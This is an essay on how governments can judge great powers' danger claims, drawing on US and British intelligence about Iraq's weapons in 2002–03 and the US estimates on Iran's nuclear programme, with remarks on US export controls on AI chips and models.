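# How far to trust a great power's risk claims, from Iraq's weapons to frontier AI

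## Why governments must judge dangers they cannot see for themselves

A risk claim is a public statement by a state or company (the claimant) that a danger exists, made to support a measure such as an export ban, a demand for inspections, sanctions or a war. The judging government is the one that must decide whether to believe the claim and whether to go along with the measure. Great powers make many risk claims because they own the satellites and laboratories that detect dangers early and have the means to act. The best-known examples concern weapons, especially the false claims the United States made about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Since 2022 the United States has also cited national security to justify limiting other countries' access to advanced artificial intelligence.

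Typically, a leading state announces that a technology is too dangerous to spread. It holds most of the evidence and keeps much of it secret, sometimes for the good reason that publication would expose a source. It also gains if other countries stay behind. Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay for a Pakistani newspaper, describes how this looks to one of those countries. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted American oversight. Pakistan, which later came under US sanctions for its own nuclear programme, learned that the expertise came on a lease, "with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". Ahmad sees the same bargain in AI, and quotes the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 on its goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that goal has a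 motive to exaggerate the danger of sharing, though the danger may still be real.

A government judging another state's risk claim can make two kinds of error. It can accept a false claim and needlessly give up a technology or join a sanctions regime or a war, or it can reject a true claim and help a real danger spread, perhaps to its own territory. Believing by default lets the claimant shut out a competitor merely by asserting a danger. Disbelieving by default wrongly treats the claimant's interest as proof that the claim is false, when a state with a motive to warn will also warn if the danger is real. Being more or less willing to believe such claims makes one error rarer but the other more common, so a government can reduce both only by getting better evidence or making better use of what it has.

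US intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated the threat from Iraq. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq that in November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been far closer than that. This humbled them and shaped their assessments for years, until in 2002 they overestimated the threat.

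### How analysts make an intelligence estimate

An assessment is what analysts conclude from the evidence, as distinct from what political leaders say about it. It starts from raw reports, such as an intercepted call, a satellite photograph or an agent's account of a meeting. The officers who collect a report attach notes on the source and its reliability, and analysts then weigh the report against everything else the agencies know. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, writes in *What They Want to Hear* that a raw report "stops being intelligence and becomes ammunition" without its caveats.

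The most formal American intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the procedure. Usually a senior official or Congress requests an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, circulates terms of reference that set the questions, and one or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then review the draft line by line. The agency heads approve the result, which goes to the president, senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress.

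*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) follows the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme through this process. The estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and the agencies reviewed it line by line in several rounds, each lasting days. Because of the Iraq failure, the council by then required the agencies that had collected the reports to formally review their sources. When new information arrived in the first half of 2007, the team reopened a nearly finished draft and checked, among other things, whether Iran had planted the information. The 2002 estimate on Iraq, by contrast, took four weeks.

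An intelligence estimate opens with its main conclusions, called key judgements, which are the part a government is most likely to publish. Dissents appear beside them or in footnotes. In 2007 most US agencies thought that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013, and the published text records the disagreement. When the agencies all agree, their agreement deserves less weight than it seems to, because their judgements are not fully independent. A 2004 internal review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the drafters of an estimate are usually the same analysts whose earlier work it draws on.

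Two different scales describe how sure the analysts are. One is likelihood. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for all US agencies, the words have fixed meanings:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
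| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The other scale is confidence, which describes how well founded a judgement is. According to the explanation published with the 2007 estimate, high confidence generally means that the analysts have high-quality information or that the nature of the question allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources. These levels are not probabilities, so an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads.

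The 2007 explanation warns that high-confidence judgements "still carry a risk of being wrong". They also apply only to the exact proposition stated. The 2007 key judgements opened with high confidence that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in 2003. A footnote restricted the phrase to weapon design and covert uranium work, which excluded the declared enrichment plants that most worried other governments. Much of the public debate missed the footnote. The same analysts had high confidence that Iran could eventually build a weapon if it chose to, but wrote that they did not know whether it intended to. A claimant could quote the first judgement accurately and leave out the uncertainty about intent.

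Even insiders mix up the two scales. The 2007 text contains the judgement, "with low confidence", that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, which leaves a reader unsure how worried to be. Current rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but researchers at the US National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper that dates from about 2019, found that the confusion persisted. All agencies stressed the quality of the sources when setting confidence levels, but only some also weighed the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. A government judging another's claims should ask what a confidence level is based on before giving it any weight.

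### Politicization and honest error

Politicization means bending an assessment, or its public presentation, to suit a policy. In *The Perils of Politicization* (2010), Pillar draws on 28 years at the CIA to argue that some politicization is inevitable, because intelligence services work for the leaders who must win support for the policy.

Direct pressure is the crudest form. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in 2005, a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest for his call with the president. During the Vietnam War, the US command wanted a low count of enemy troops, and the agencies settled the dispute by defining the total to exclude certain militias. Readers could find the fuller picture only in the footnotes and back pages. Pillar thinks such pressure is uncommon and often fails because analysts recognize and resent it.

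More often, analysts receive no order but know from speeches and meetings what their leaders want to hear. The evidence on a hard question is usually so thin that slight pressure is enough to change the conclusion. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time. President Johnson's administration wanted them to conclude that there had been a second attack. They did, and were probably wrong. Analysts also infer what leaders want from the questions officials keep asking, and from managers who demand more proof for unwelcome drafts than for welcome ones.

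Policy preferences can lead intelligence agencies to understate a danger as easily as to overstate it. In 1962 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the Kennedy administration had publicly played down the possibility. Sometimes the preference is the analysts' own. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes how CIA economists long denied that arms for North Vietnamese forces were passing through a Cambodian port. A later CIA history found that some of them had feared giving the military an excuse to widen the war.

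By publishing intelligence selectively, leaders can bypass their analysts' conclusions without changing them. In July 2026 the White House released raw reports to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 US election, although US intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not try to interfere. Curlee points out that one CIA note in the release had no date, no authoring office and no description of its source. A foreign government can check for these details without seeing anything secret.

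Leaders may also claim more than a sound assessment supports. In 1969 Senator William Fulbright complained that the CIA director's private account of new Soviet missiles "sure didn't sound like" what the defence secretary was saying in public. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, on whose work Curlee draws, thinks the trouble often begins with overselling, because a leader who has staked his credibility on a threat then needs the analysis to match.

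Honest error can produce the same false claim. The WMD Commission blamed the Iraq failure on poor collection and poor analysis. Analysts had begun with a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq still had hidden weapons, and became so sure of it that they read missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The commission found no evidence of political pressure. Critics disputed this at once. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, pointed to a passage deep in the commission's own report about two CIA analysts whom managers had removed after they questioned a key source. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* complained that the inquiry had passed over whether President Bush and his aides overstated the intelligence they received. Rovner, in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), argued that pressure did shape the estimates. From the summer of 2002 they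 grew more ominous and lost their caveats, and the upper figure for one stockpile rose fivefold without any new information.

Bad tradecraft alone does not easily explain Rovner's evidence, though bad tradecraft and politicization could both have played a part. An outsider can seldom separate the two. As Pillar notes, nobody can show what an intelligence service would have concluded if its leaders had wanted a different answer. Accusations of politicization are also used for political advantage. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) describes Republicans and Democrats accusing each other of corrupting intelligence, so a government that is judging a risk claim should not take either the claim or such accusations on trust. It does better to look for signs it can observe, such as a judgement that becomes more certain without new evidence. Honest errors also spread between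 countries. Other major services believed that Iraq had the weapons, so a friendly service's agreement would have been little protection.

### Inspectors, the Security Council and controls on AI

A government judging a nuclear danger can also turn to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept its inspections; the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes accept them only voluntarily. Under the basic agreement, inspectors mostly visit sites that the state has declared. They can request access to other sites but cannot force entry. An optional additional protocol gives them wider access. These limits mattered in the case of Iran. In 2002 Iranian dissidents revealed two undisclosed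 nuclear sites. At the time, Iran's agreement required it to declare a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived there. Iran signed the additional protocol in 2003, observed it for about two years and never ratified it.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but its board of governors can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can demand a change of conduct, impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorize force. In Iran's case, the Council demanded an end to enrichment in mid-2006 and imposed sanctions that December. Such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. An inspector's finding can therefore be correct and lead to no action. Sanctions show that the great powers agreed, which is weaker evidence of a breach than an inspection.

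No treaty gives inspectors comparable rights over AI, and restrictions on AI take several forms. Some limit access to chips. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need large numbers of specialized processors, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced processors to China. These rules change often. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed them again within months in return for a share of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chip itself was too dangerous to sell. Other controls stop foreigners from using a finished model, as the Commerce Department briefly did with two frontier models in June 2026. These controls immediately affect every hospital or company that has built on the model.

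A limit on training would bar a country, or everyone, from making models above a certain size, which regulators usually measure by the computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above one such threshold but does not ban them. A ban would go further than the other controls, which still allow a country to build its own models. An outsider with access can test what a finished model does, but the case for a chip control or a training ban rests on a forecast about models that nobody has built yet.

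### The order of the judgement

A judging government can begin with the steps that need only public documents and leave until later those that need the claimant's cooperation.

1. Split the claim into parts that evidence could support or refute separately.
2. Trace each piece of evidence to its source, and see how many sources there really are.
3. Compare what the analysts assessed with what the leaders said.
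4. Count the claimant's past accusations, including those that proved correct.
5. Work out how far the word of an interested source should change one's opinion.
6. Look for acts that would have been too expensive for a claimant who did not believe the claim.
7. Find out whether the people who made the assessment could disagree without losing their jobs.
8. Seek a check by someone whom the claimant does not control. For AI this means asking what an outsider can test at all.
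9. See how other governments with different interests have read the same claim.
10. Decide what to accept, for how long, and what to ask for in return.

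## Splitting a claim into testable parts, as Iraq in 2002 and 2003 shows

In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The phrase covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which differ greatly in how many people they can kill and how hard they are to make. Perkovich (2004), in *Truth or Dare*, blamed this "buzz-term" for clouding the debate, because nuclear weapons are far more dangerous than chemical ones. The two governments also combined the questions of whether Iraq already had such weapons, whether it was making more, and whether it would use them or give them to terrorists.

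The case for war needed a yes to more than one of these questions. According to *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004), its basic proposition was that Iraq's weapons might one day reach Islamist terrorists. Suppose a government assessing the case had put the chance that Iraq had chemical weapons at 90%, and the chance that it would pass them to terrorists, if it had them, at 10%. The chance of terrorists getting chemical weapons from Iraq would then have been 9%. Even conclusive proof that Iraq had the weapons would have raised that only to 10%.

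The US intelligence agencies did separate these questions in their National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. In its summary, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), they stated how confident they were in each answer:

| What the agencies judged | Confidence | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | High | It had the missiles but no significant stocks of the rest |
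| Iraq could build a bomb within a year of obtaining enough weapons-grade material | High | Never tested |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but will probably have one by 2007–2009 | Moderate | It had no weapon and no active programme |
| When Iraq would use its weapons, whether it would secretly attack the United States, whether it would share weapons with al-Qaeda | Low | It had no such weapons to use or share |

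The agencies were most confident that the weapons existed and least confident about what Iraq would do with them. Foreign governments could not read this in time, because the White House released the key judgements only in July 2003. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002), omitted the confidence levels. It also omitted "we judge" from the opening sentence and an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. An Australian parliamentary committee later reprinted the key judgements with the missing words marked.

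### The aluminium tubes and the uranium

The nuclear claim rested mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. US agencies learned of the attempt in 2001 and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that bombs need. The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The WMD Commission recounts that Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about a rocket with tubes of exactly the same size and material.

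Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge. The CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers, and many analysts took it as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. But centrifuges built from these tubes would have worked so poorly that Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 or more. The agencies also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them. When the Department of Energy asked an American manufacturer to price tubes with less exacting specifications, the manufacturer quoted $19.27 a tube. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

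The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Department of Energy, and the classified estimate recorded both dissents. The CIA's public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, so readers could not tell that these included the government's own nuclear experts. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged the controversy to the UN Security Council but said most US experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Deferring to specialists would not have settled the matter, because the Army's experts on conventional weapons had wrongly called the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

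After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It found some details that rockets did not fully explain, such as Iraq's demand for more precisely made tubes than its rockets seemed to need. The team attributed this demand partly to engineers' fear of being blamed for inaccurate rockets.

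The evidence on uranium was much weaker. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake). The US agencies left this out of their key judgements, and the State Department's bureau called the African reports "highly dubious". But the British government's dossier of 24 September 2002 included the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and President Bush repeated it in January 2003, citing the British. American officials had held the documents behind the story since October 2002, but the CIA had not checked whether they were genuine. When IAEA experts finally received the documents, they recognized at once that they were forged. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, a secret memo of 11 March 2003, accepted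 the IAEA's finding.

Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry still defended the dossier's wording because Britain had separate reports about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and found that it had turned down an offer in 2001. Even a true report would have proved little about a bomb, because Iraq already held about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium under yearly IAEA inspection. A secret supply might have saved it time, but only if it could enrich the material, so the argument again depended on the tubes.

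### Mobile laboratories and chemical stocks

The most alarming "high confidence" judgement concerned biological weapons, and almost all of the evidence for it came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks. That service passed about 100 of his reports to the Americans between January 2000 and September 2001 but would not let them question him. In December 2000 the US agencies wrote that a single source "suggests" Iraq had made biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they were stating flatly that Iraq had biological weapons.

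Powell told the Security Council about four human sources: Curveball and three people who had each supplied a single report. US officials had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and it ended up back in the estimate. Another recanted after the war.

Curveball's account had visible faults. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used, and analysts guessed that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. A CIA division chief recalled that in the autumn of 2002 an officer of the allied service handling Curveball told him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny saying so. Other CIA officials do not remember hearing of the warning, and it never reached Powell. No agency dissented from this part of the estimate, so a foreign reader of the full classified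 text would have found no hint of these doubts. Asking the allied service would not have helped either, since it kept endorsing Curveball officially.

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Two trailers that American officials had displayed as mobile laboratories turned out to be for making hydrogen.

The belief that Iraq had chemical weapons was better supported. Iraq had used them against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, and it had never accounted for all it had made. But the agencies wrote in the classified estimate that they had "little specific information" on the current stockpile, and in the same sentence put it at 100 to 500 tons, much of it made in the past year. Powell gave the Council the same range and called it conservative.

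The British government wrote in its dossier that Iraq could fire chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler later criticized it for not explaining that the underlying intelligence report seemed to concern short-range battlefield weapons. Brian Jones, the chief specialist on chemical and biological weapons in British defence intelligence, had tried to tone down the government's claims. His superiors deflected him, according to a Federation of American Scientists review of his memoir. After the war, searchers found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed producing them.

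### Missiles, drones and terrorists

The agencies were right about missiles. Iraq had built some that flew farther than the 150 kilometres the Security Council allowed, and UN inspectors confirmed this before the war. A government that rejected everything Washington said about Iraq would have been wrong on this point.

Most agencies judged that Iraq was probably building drones to spread germs. The US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed because the new drone's small size made reconnaissance a more likely purpose. As with the tubes, the people who knew the hardware best were among the dissenters.

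The alleged links to terrorists mattered most to the case for war and had the least support. In the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq seemed to be holding back from attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a stronger reason to invade. They thought that Saddam Hussein might help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack if he were desperate, and that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if Saddam believed his regime was about to fall. By the agencies' own reasoning, an invasion would make the feared attack more likely. A government that split the claim into parts would have noticed this without secret information of its own, if it had seen the estimate.

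Powell nevertheless spoke of a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and no active ties to al-Qaeda at the time, but it had dealt with Osama bin Laden before. In War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Samuel Helfont, a historian of Saddam's Iraq, points to Iraqi records showing that officials met bin Laden in 1995 and that Saddam approved his request for propaganda broadcasts into Saudi Arabia. Iraq seems to have lost touch with him after he moved to Afghanistan in 1996. Some critics of the alleged link therefore went too far when they argued that a secular dictator would never deal with Islamists. But a listener could easily infer the false claim "Iraq is working with al-Qaeda" from the true claim "Iraq has had contact with al-Qaeda".

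### What the inspectors told the Security Council

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear inspections. They reported to the Security Council in public, so any government could compare their findings with the American claims.

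In his first full report to the Council, *An Update on Inspection*, on 27 January 2003, Blix (2003) said that Iraqi records left 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for, containing about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He also said that Iraq had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. Iraq let inspectors in promptly but did little to answer their questions, and he doubted that it had genuinely accepted disarmament. At the same meeting, nine days before Powell's speech, ElBaradei said he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, according to a UN press release carried by Scoop, *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*.

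In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix said that more than 400 inspections had turned up no banned weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. He warned against concluding that the 1,000 tonnes existed just because nobody could account for them. He also questioned two satellite pictures that Powell had presented as evidence that Iraqis cleared chemical weapons from a depot before an inspection. The pictures were taken weeks apart, and the movement could just as easily have been routine.

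Intelligence tips gave the inspectors another way to test the claims. One tip led them to documents about uranium enrichment in a private house, but others led to sites that held nothing banned. A government judging such claims can ask the claimant whether it has given inspectors its best leads, and what they found when they followed them. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, delivered on 7 March, Blix (2003) said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. His teams had looked for mobile laboratories and found food-testing vehicles, and had used radar to search for underground factories and found none. Iraq had begun to destroy its illegal missiles. He thought settling the main open questions would take months, rather than weeks or years.

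ElBaradei was much more definite that day. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he reported on 218 inspections at 141 sites. His experts had found from Iraqi design papers and committee minutes that Iraq repeatedly changed the tubes' specifications while trying to make a copied rocket work. They thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for centrifuges. ElBaradei also reported that the Niger documents were "not authentic" and that he had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

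These findings were public at the time. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* reported the forgery in a story datelined the same day. Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003) noted that Powell repeated the claim about the tubes at that meeting. The United Nations (2003) record of the session shows that the foreign ministers of France, Russia and China asked for inspections to continue. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

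A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against some weapons than others. A programme to enrich uranium needs large installations and specialized equipment, so inspectors with free access would probably have found signs of one. Germs and chemicals are easier to move and hide. By 7 March an outsider could have rejected the nuclear claim with some confidence and doubted the claim about mobile laboratories, but could not have settled whether Iraq had chemical stocks. Blix still had not settled that question in June, after his inspectors had left Iraq. According to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he said that banned items might exist but that the gaps in Iraq's accounts did not prove it.

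### Why the assessments were wrong

Analysts had good reasons to start out suspicious of Iraq. They had underestimated its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and they had underestimated its biological weapons work too. They had thought that Iraq might have made 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in 1995 it admitted to more than 30,000. Freedman observes that people who assumed Iraq had more weapons than it declared "were rarely proved wrong" during the 1990s. By 2002 analysts were reading even Iraq's denials as cover stories.

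Iraq made its innocence hard to prove by first hiding part of its arsenal from inspectors, then destroying much of it secretly and without records. In the late 1990s Saddam told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Helfont reports that historians have found no trace, in millions of pages of Iraqi records, of a deliberate strategy to deter Iran by leaving the world unsure whether Iraq had weapons. Many people still believe Saddam had such a strategy, a story that grew out of his interrogation by the FBI.

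Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors partly because they wanted access to the security service that had hidden the weapons, which also protected him from coups. He had good reason to think that American intelligence, which was trying to overthrow him, had penetrated the inspections. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes a "cheater's dilemma" in which outsiders trusted Iraq less each time it confessed to an old lie. Refusing inspection is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks, because a regime with no weapons to hide may still refuse in order to protect itself.

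The official inquiries agreed that the intelligence was poor but differed on who was to blame. In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the key judgements overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. It blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning a shared belief. In Britain the same month, Butler found no deliberate distortion but thought that the dossier had relied on the intelligence more than its quality justified. The Robb-Silberman Commission on WMD blamed the agencies in 2005. Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry, the harshest on political leaders, concluded in 2016 that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had joined the invasion before peaceful options ran out.

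Scholars still disagree about the main cause. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, mainly blamed honest error. He argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion, since active weapons programmes were the most plausible explanation of Iraq's behaviour.

Pillar and Rovner, by contrast, think that political pressure shaped the estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists signs of it, including the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA and a separate intelligence unit that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. It says the shift in the assessments "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Even the WMD Commission recorded an admission from a Department of Energy analyst. The department had rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq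 was reviving its nuclear programme, partly because of the Niger reports. The analyst denied that anyone had pressed them, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

Dates help to separate these explanations. The CIA misread the tubes in 2001, before the September attacks, and Curveball's stories were already raising the estimates in 2000, under President Clinton. Pressure for war in 2002 cannot have caused those mistakes, but it could explain why they persisted despite so many warnings and why the wording became more certain. Most of the exaggeration about terrorism came from political leaders. When the Senate committee compared speeches with intelligence in 2008, it found that most statements about chemical and biological weapons matched what the agencies had wrongly reported, but that the suggestion of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda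 did not match the intelligence.

Chaim Kaufmann, another political scientist, asked in 2004 why a democracy with a free press did not catch the errors. He argued that the White House controlled which intelligence was released, while the press and the opposition deferred to it after the September 11 attacks. Perkovich likewise faults legislatures, journalists and his own profession, think tanks. The inspectors' reports support this view, because they contained much of the evidence against the nuclear claim and were public before the war.

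Few people abroad believed the error was honest. In a Pew survey of March 2004, 82% of the French and 69% of Germans said that American and British leaders had lied about the weapons, compared with 41% of Britons and 31% of Americans. Freedman reports that even Poland's president, whose country had sent troops, said he was uncomfortable at having been "deceived". The inquiries do not show that the leaders knew the weapons did not exist. But a claimant that has been so wrong will be trusted less the next time, even if its next warning is true.

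### Who wanted the measure before the evidence arrived

A government judging a risk claim can learn a good deal by checking whether the proposed action came before the evidence for it. In January 1998 Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who later ran the Pentagon under President Bush, signed an open letter calling for the removal of Saddam's regime. That October, President Clinton signed a law supporting the Iraqi opposition. In a November 1998 poll, 70% of Americans said that any use of force should aim to overthrow Saddam, while 25% preferred to use it in support of the UN. The intelligence behind the later public case hardly existed yet. The informant Curveball had not begun to talk, and nobody in Washington had heard of the aluminium tubes.

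Members of Congress requested the formal assessment only in September 2002, when the debate about military action was already under way, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the 2004 Senate report. It was the agencies' first National Intelligence Estimate devoted to these Iraqi weapons. Freedman finds that the two governments examined the quality of their intelligence only after they had chosen their approach. John Prados and Christopher Ames, who studied the declassified documents, go further and say that leaders seriously considered no course but war.

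A claimant that already wanted the measure would probably have made its case on weak evidence too, so the other government has to examine the evidence itself. The claim may still be true. Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz may have wanted Saddam gone because they sincerely feared his weapons. In 1990 the nuclear danger from Iraq was real, even though the first President Bush wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and his administration took up the danger partly because it persuaded the public better than the principle of resisting aggression.

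*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a 2025 online essay whose author disclaims expertise on the war, applies this history to AI. It argues that the September 11 attacks gave power to a faction that already wanted to invade Iraq, although Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks. An AI disaster might likewise give power to people worried about a different danger. If criminals used a model to cause mass deaths, for example, those most worried about AI systems escaping human control might gain influence. The disaster would not be evidence for their view, though they might be right.

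The same thing can happen to people who oppose restrictions. One reader of the essay cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained an excellent model with unexpectedly little computing power. Some analysts thought this made American limits on chip exports more important, but the reader thought it probably helped opponents of the limits by making the limits look futile. After such an event, a government judging the claim can check whether the measure was already being proposed before the event, and what danger its supporters said at the time it would prevent.

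## Tracing evidence to its source, as in the Iran dispute from 2003 to 2015

About 100 reports that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks came from a single informant. This kind of repetition was harder to spot in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, because several countries passed intelligence to the IAEA, which used it in its own reports. A government that read an American estimate and then an IAEA report with a similar conclusion could not easily tell whether both relied on the same evidence.

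### How a weapons programme can stop while enrichment continues

A uranium bomb needs a high share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can raise that share from under 1% in natural uranium to about 4% for most power stations, or to about 90% for a bomb. An enrichment plant alone therefore does not show what its owner intends.

Designing the weapon is separate from enriching the uranium. Engineers turn the enriched uranium into metal and shape it into a core. They surround the core with explosives that must go off at many points at almost the same time, so that the blast squeezes it evenly, and they add a small source of neutrons to start the chain reaction. They can test much of this with a substitute metal such as tungsten. To put the bomb on a missile, they must also fit it inside the nose cone and make sure it survives the flight and explodes at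 the right height. This work takes far less space and equipment than enrichment, so it is easier to hide.

In 2007, US analysts wrote that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", a phrase they defined to exclude declared enrichment plants. At the time, Iran was installing more centrifuges at one of those plants, Natanz. A country that already has a weapon design still has to wait until it has enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Treverton criticizes the published judgements for never explaining that the supply of bomb material would determine how soon Iran could have a weapon.

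### The estimates of 2005 and 2007

In May 2005 the US agencies had high confidence that Iran "currently is determined to develop nuclear weapons". They published no summary at the time, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, but the conclusion became known. Washington used its assessments to persuade other governments to act against Iran. In their draft of June 2007 the agencies still held much the same view, but new intelligence that year led them to reverse the main finding.

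The published summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), has a table comparing the two estimates. The analysts now had high confidence that Iranian military bodies had worked on a bomb under government direction until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped for at least several years. They had only moderate confidence that the work had not restarted by mid-2007, and moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building one. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme.

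The forecast hardly changed. In 2005 the agencies thought Iran was unlikely to have a weapon before the early to middle 2010s, and in 2007 most of them estimated that it would have enough uranium for one sometime between 2010 and 2015.

The analysts had written this for officials who knew the subject. On 27 November 2007 the heads of the agencies decided to keep the key judgements secret. President Bush overruled them within days, and the government released the text on 3 December. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, said it was released because the United States had used its earlier assessment to win over other countries and owed them the correction, and because the White House expected a leak. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Congress had also asked for an unclassified summary the year before.

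Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later complained that European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions had faded, although the analysts believed that international pressure had caused the halt. The Security Council still passed two more resolutions on Iran's programme in 2008 and another in 2010, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). The Council's main demand was that Iran stop enriching uranium, and the estimate had given no reason to drop it.

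### Who had politicized the intelligence?

Bush's critics took the new estimate as evidence that his administration had exaggerated the threat from Iran, as it had with Iraq. The texts only partly support this. Analysts had judged in 2005 that Iran was determined to get the bomb, and they still thought so in June 2007. A leader who repeated that judgement was not going beyond the intelligence, even though the intelligence was too confident about what Iran wanted at the time. The charge is stronger for the last weeks before publication, when, as Fingar recalled, intelligence officials had already told a few senior people in the administration and Congress that the judgement on weapons work might change.

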